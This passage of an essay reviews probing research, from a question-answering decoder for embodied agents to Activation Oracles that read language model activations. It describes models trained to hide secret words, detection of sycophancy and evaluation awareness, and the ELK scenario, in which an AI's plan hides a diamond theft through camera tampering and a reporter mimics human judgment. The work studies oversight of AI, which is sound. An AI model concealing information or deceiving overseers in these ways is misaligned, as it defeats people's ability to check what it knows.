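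Later work supports that caution. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the models' internal features instead of using their prediction errors. In one test, on videos from the same three collections, a probe that could follow changes over time judged both videos of a pair correctly 95 per cent of the time with V-JEPA and 90 per cent with VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels. On a second benchmark, with only 51 scenes in its test set, the original VideoMAE came first with 74 per cent, against 66 for the best V-JEPA model.

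Pixel prediction may therefore leave more information in a network than we would infer from its prediction errors, unless the probe learned much of the task from its own training videos. Punzo and colleagues found that no training objective was consistently best. Their models also differed in training data, and none was an agent that had to remember a room. The 2020 paper's finding that the choice of predictive objective matters has held up better than its ranking of pixel prediction above the alternative.

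### What agents learn from reward alone

The LSTM agent's failure has a simpler explanation, and Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, provide a theorem that helps to make it precise. Suppose two environments look identical at some point but require different actions there. They proved that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must arrive at that point with different memories. If $D$ measures the difference between the two distributions of memory states, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), then

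$$D \ge 1 - \eta_1 - \eta_2, \qquad \eta_i = \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_i}\,\Delta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is how far the agent falls short of the best possible return, $\rho$ is the lowest probability of reaching the point among nearly optimal agents, $\gamma^{t_i}$ is the discount on rewards at the time the agent gets there, and $\Delta$ is the loss from a wrong action. Suppose nearly optimal agents always reach the point, discounting is negligible, the loss from a wrong action is 1, and the agent falls short by 0.1. Then each $\eta$ is 0.1 and $D$ is at least 0.8.

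Colour never meets this condition in the 2020 exploration task, because pink and white chairs require the same movements. The theorem allows an agent to retain the colour anyway, but doing so would not increase its reward.

A navigating agent does, however, need geometry to choose its actions. Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, trained a recurrent agent in mazes using only rewards. It saw only a patch three cells wide, yet it reached the goal in 96 per cent of 10,000 new mazes. Its internal states correlated closely with the shape of its paths, and when Jin and Jia disturbed the dimensions most involved, its paths doubled in length and its success rate halved. These states reflect where the agent goes, which is quite different from what a maze contains.

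Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, come closer to decoding such facts. They trained a navigation agent in simulation, ran it on a real robot, and used a probe to decode from its memory a map of free and blocked space in the surrounding three metres. But this agent had much more help with geometry than the 2020 agents, which had only images, actions and rewards. It also received distance measurements and estimates of its own position, and an additional training signal taught it where the goal lay relative to itself.

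Agents don't always learn information that would be useful to them, either. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents to find food and water and avoid predators in a simulated landscape. The agents explored it and then returned to good patches by direct routes, without a predictive model of the world. Some were also trained to estimate their own position. Those that weren't did worse in large arenas, which the researchers attribute to the agents' inability to work out where they were. Knowing their position would have earned these agents more reward, but training on reward alone didn't teach them to track it.

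## What can such a probe tell us about the inside of an agent?

Das and colleagues recommend their decoder because its answers are readable, it can handle a range of questions, and, they say, the method suits any kind of model. They hardly tested the last claim, since all their agents had the same LSTM core and the decoder, also an LSTM, took over the agent's internal state directly. To question another kind of network, a researcher would need a different way to feed its state into the decoder.

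Hill and colleagues write that one can "simply ask an agent what it knows about its environment", but a decoder produces the answers. Treating them as the agent's knowledge requires further assumptions, each of which could be wrong.

### Did the agent or the decoder do the work?

Researchers who probed language models had already run into this problem. Suppose a probe correctly labels words as nouns or verbs using only a language model's vectors. The vectors may encode grammar, or they may only identify each word, and the probe may have memorised that "table" is usually a noun.

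To tell these cases apart, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random. "Table" might get tag 12 wherever it appeared. The language model can't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They called the gap between the two scores selectivity:

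$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums, scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 on the random tags, so its selectivity was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the second could have got most of its score by memorising.

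Selectivity also has problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one. This suggests that the control score depends partly on the model, and not only on the probe's capacity to memorise.

Memorisation is less of a concern in the 2020 study because every episode had new objects in new places. The decoder can't have memorised the colour of a chair in a room it has never encountered, and its only source of information about that room is the agent's internal state. When the decoder clearly beats the question-only baseline, the information it used must have been in that state.

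It's harder to tell what form the information was in. Perhaps the SimCore agent's state holds something like a compressed picture of the room, and the decoder learned from its labelled examples which shapes people call teddies. The category would then have come from the decoder rather than the agent. We wouldn't normally say that a photograph knows there is a teddy in it, even though it contains that information.

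Das and colleagues can partly answer this objection. The same decoder failed on the LSTM agent at every depth they tried, so it can't produce the answers on its own. This doesn't show how much of the computation happened in the SimCore agent and how much in the decoder.

A control task could have helped here. For example, the researchers could have sorted the 500 combinations of colour and type into arbitrary groups and trained the decoder to name an object's group from the agent's state. The agent couldn't have learned these groups, so a high score would have shown that the decoder can learn categories that the agent hadn't.

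### What a wrong answer leaves open

A failed answer doesn't show that the agent lacks the information. CPC|A's state, for example, yielded a better map of the room than the LSTM agent's, but hardly better answers. We can't tell from the map what the extra information was. It might have been the positions of objects without their types or colours.

The depth test also doesn't prove that the LSTM agent's state lacks the answers, because a different kind of decoder might find them. *Excess Separability* (2026) sums up the usual view that a negative result from a linear probe is weak evidence that a property is absent, because it shows only that a linear probe can't read the property at the chosen point in the network. The 2020 decoder is more powerful than a linear probe, but its failures likewise show only that this decoder couldn't read the answers from the state it was given.

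The scoring also misses partial information. Das and colleagues counted only the decoder's top answer, so if "pink" always came a close second to "red" for pink chairs, the decoder would score zero on them even though the state contained enough information to rule out most other colours.

### Does the agent use what the decoder finds?

A network can also contain information that has no effect on what it does. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed evidence that a probe may learn to predict a property irrelevant to the network's original task. To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to alter that information and observe whether the network's behavior changes. Das and colleagues did not do this with their agents.

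In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (2022), Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues used a method called iSEE. It uses a probe made of decision trees to predict facts about the agent's situation from the units of its recurrent memory, then ranks the units by how much they contribute to each prediction. The researchers then switched off the highest-ranked units by fixing each at its average value, and let the agent continue its task.

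Some of their agents had to find a named object, such as a bowl. Switching off the 10 units that best predicted whether the target was visible made these agents' routes much less efficient, while switching off as many as 50 random units had no significant effect. The agents evidently relied on the units that carried this information.

Other agents had to travel to a given point, using a sensor that gave its distance and direction. The probe could predict from their memory which nearby spots were free of obstacles. This worked even for untrained agents, probably because the sensor readings contained some of this information. But when the researchers switched off up to 50 of the relevant units, the agents' performance hardly changed. Either the agents didn't use the information, or the remaining units held copies of it.

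Interventions can mislead too. The probe could also predict how far these agents had come from their starting point, and switching off the 50 units most relevant to that prediction brought their success rate close to zero. This does not show that the agents relied on that distance, because six of those units also carried information about the distance to the target, and switching off only those six was enough to cause a drastic drop.

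In the 2020 study, erasing the SimCore agent's record of colours would probably have changed its behaviour little, because colour never affected its reward. To find out whether the agent could act on this information, researchers would first have to give it a task that depends on colour, such as visiting only pink chairs. The 2020 results show that colour is available in the agent's state, but if knowing a fact also requires being able to use it, they don't yet show that the agent knows the colour.

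### From agents to language models

Researchers now question language models in a similar way. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, and at each layer it computes a vector, called an activation, for every token. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a copy of a language model to answer questions about the original model's activations. To get training data, they placed instructions before ordinary prompts and had a GPT model write questions and answers about the instructions.

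Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this method to a wider range of training tasks. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the language model under study, plus a small set of added weights that training adjusts. To use one, a researcher runs the original model on a prompt and saves its activations from one layer. The researcher then gives the oracle a second prompt, which contains a placeholder for each saved vector and a question such as "Is this statement true?" Early in the oracle's processing, a program adds the saved vectors at the placeholders:

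$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here $v_i$ is the saved vector and $h_i$ is the oracle's own vector at the same placeholder. The formula rescales $v_i$ to the length of $h_i$, so only the direction of $v_i$ carries information. The oracle's remaining layers then process the result to produce its answer.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples. Some came from LatentQA, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment was positive. In the largest group, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the saved ones. The answers to these come from the text itself, so nobody has to label them. Training changes only the oracle's added weights, not the original model, just as the stop-gradient in 2020 kept the question-answering training from changing the agent.

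| | 2020 decoder | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Network under study | An exploring agent | A language model |
| What the probe receives | The whole internal state at one moment | Activations from one layer, for one or more tokens |
| Starting point of the probe | A new network | A copy of the network under study |
| Training questions | Nine templates | Instructions, properties of texts, neighbouring text |
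| Answers | One word | Free text |

The likeness is structural. Karvonen and colleagues say that their work builds directly on LatentQA, and they don't cite the 2020 paper.

In their hardest test, the oracle had to find a secret word. Other researchers had trained 20 models, each to give hints about a different word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. The word wasn't in the text, and the oracle hadn't been trained on activations from these models. On another test with hidden instructions, its lead was much smaller, 59 per cent to 52.

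### Answers that come from the oracle

An activation oracle starts out with everything the original model has learned, so it can answer some questions without reading the activations. The 2020 decoder had no such knowledge, and the question-only baseline measured how much it could guess. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) ran a similar baseline on politically sensitive topics that Chinese models tend to censor. The oracle revealed the censored facts more readily without the activations than with them.

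An oracle can also reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that. To control for this, Jakkli and colleagues gave a model maths problems, some complete and some missing a necessary fact. They collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear in the model's reasoning about either version. The words were the same, but the model's internal state was different. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle gave the same verdict for both versions on whether information was missing.

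Better training has helped somewhat. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) raised the chance-adjusted score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435. They still call the gains in capability marginal and report that the oracles often make things up.

An oracle can also give a wrong answer despite having relevant information. In one of their tests, the original oracle had to detect sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It was right only half the time, as if by chance, because it answered "No" to almost everything. But in 83 per cent of comparisons between a sycophantic case and an ordinary one, it scored "Yes" higher relative to "No" for the sycophantic case.

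Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on a suspicious model's activations can make it worse at questioning that model. They trained models to hide words such as "leaf" and "moon", then trained oracles on these models. An oracle trained on the original, unaltered model recovered the exact hidden word 94 per cent of the time. Oracles trained on a model hiding a different word did so 71 per cent of the time, and oracles trained on a model hiding the same word only 35 per cent.

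These figures come from models that gave hints and were trained only on the word game. When the models had learned to refuse instead, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller.

The failing oracles still held the information. A simple probe of their activations could identify the hidden word, one of five, far more often than chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva switched off the oracles' added weights in some middle layers, the probability of the correct word rose again. I suspect a trace of the word was present throughout training but so rarely helped with an answer that the oracles learned to ignore it.

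One remedy is to train the oracle on a clean model, but an auditor may not have one. *Activation oracles significantly underperform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that some unwanted behaviours emerge during a model's first stage of training. In its experiments, an oracle built from a model that already had an odd habit rarely identified that habit.

### Can an oracle tell when it is right?

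An unreliable oracle would still be useful if it gave a trustworthy measure of confidence. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested whether the confidence of four oracles was calibrated on the secret-word task, using 6,000 samples for each method. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time.

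Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 was useless. One oracle answered "100" almost every time, and another gave higher ratings on average when it was wrong. It worked better to ask the same question twenty times, with some randomness, and count how often the most common answer came up.

Scoring each of the 20 possible words directly worked best. It raised accuracy from 22–43 per cent to 53–65 per cent and separated right answers from wrong ones most clearly. Many of the oracles' wrong answers had been generic words such as "secret" or "password", which took probability away from the correct word. The 2020 decoder already worked similarly, scoring every word in a fixed vocabulary.

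However, an auditor needs a list of candidates to score, and someone looking for an unknown hidden goal doesn't have one. Torrielli and colleagues point out that the auditor also has no known examples for checking whether the oracle's confidence is justified.

### When nobody can supply the answers

In the 2020 study, the program that furnished the room also supplied the correct answers used to train and score the decoder. The secret-word researchers likewise knew the answers because they had planted the words themselves. Many questions that matter in overseeing AI systems have no such answer key. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked an oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?", about a model built for the purpose. For an ordinary model, there is no list of true beliefs to check the oracle's answer against.

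Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe what can go wrong, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes camera images and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next, much as SimCore does for the exploring agent. The system carries out plans whose predicted video looks good to people.

Some of these plans may be too complicated for anyone to understand. One might let a thief take the diamond while a tampered camera still shows it in place. The predictor needs some internal record of the tampering to predict the video correctly. So the designers train a "reporter", which plays the same role as the 2020 decoder, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

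People have to supply the training answers, and they can do so reliably only for scenes they understand. At least two kinds of reporter would fit those answers perfectly. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal information into human terms, while a "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers on every training scene, so training loss can't distinguish the honest direct translator from the human simulator. If someone steals the diamond and hides the theft by tampering with the camera, the direct translator would answer that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator would answer that it is safe.

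If people sometimes label scenes wrongly, training even favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces their mistakes. Suppose the L-shaped room had coloured lamps, and a person watching the agent's images supplied the answers instead of the program. The person would label a white chair under a pink lamp "pink". A decoder trained on such labels would learn to output the colour a person sees, even if the agent's internal state also recorded the lamp.

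The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions to this problem, includes a proposal to reward reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. It starts from two worlds with identical video, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both because it relies on the video. The test with the neutral phrases also paired identical words with different internal states, and the oracle almost never told those states apart.

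That test was possible because the researchers knew which problems were incomplete. When researchers lack such knowledge, they have to train the probe on questions they can answer and hope it stays accurate on the rest, or find a method that needs no answers. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on language models under three realistic difficulties, and no technique did reliably well on all three.
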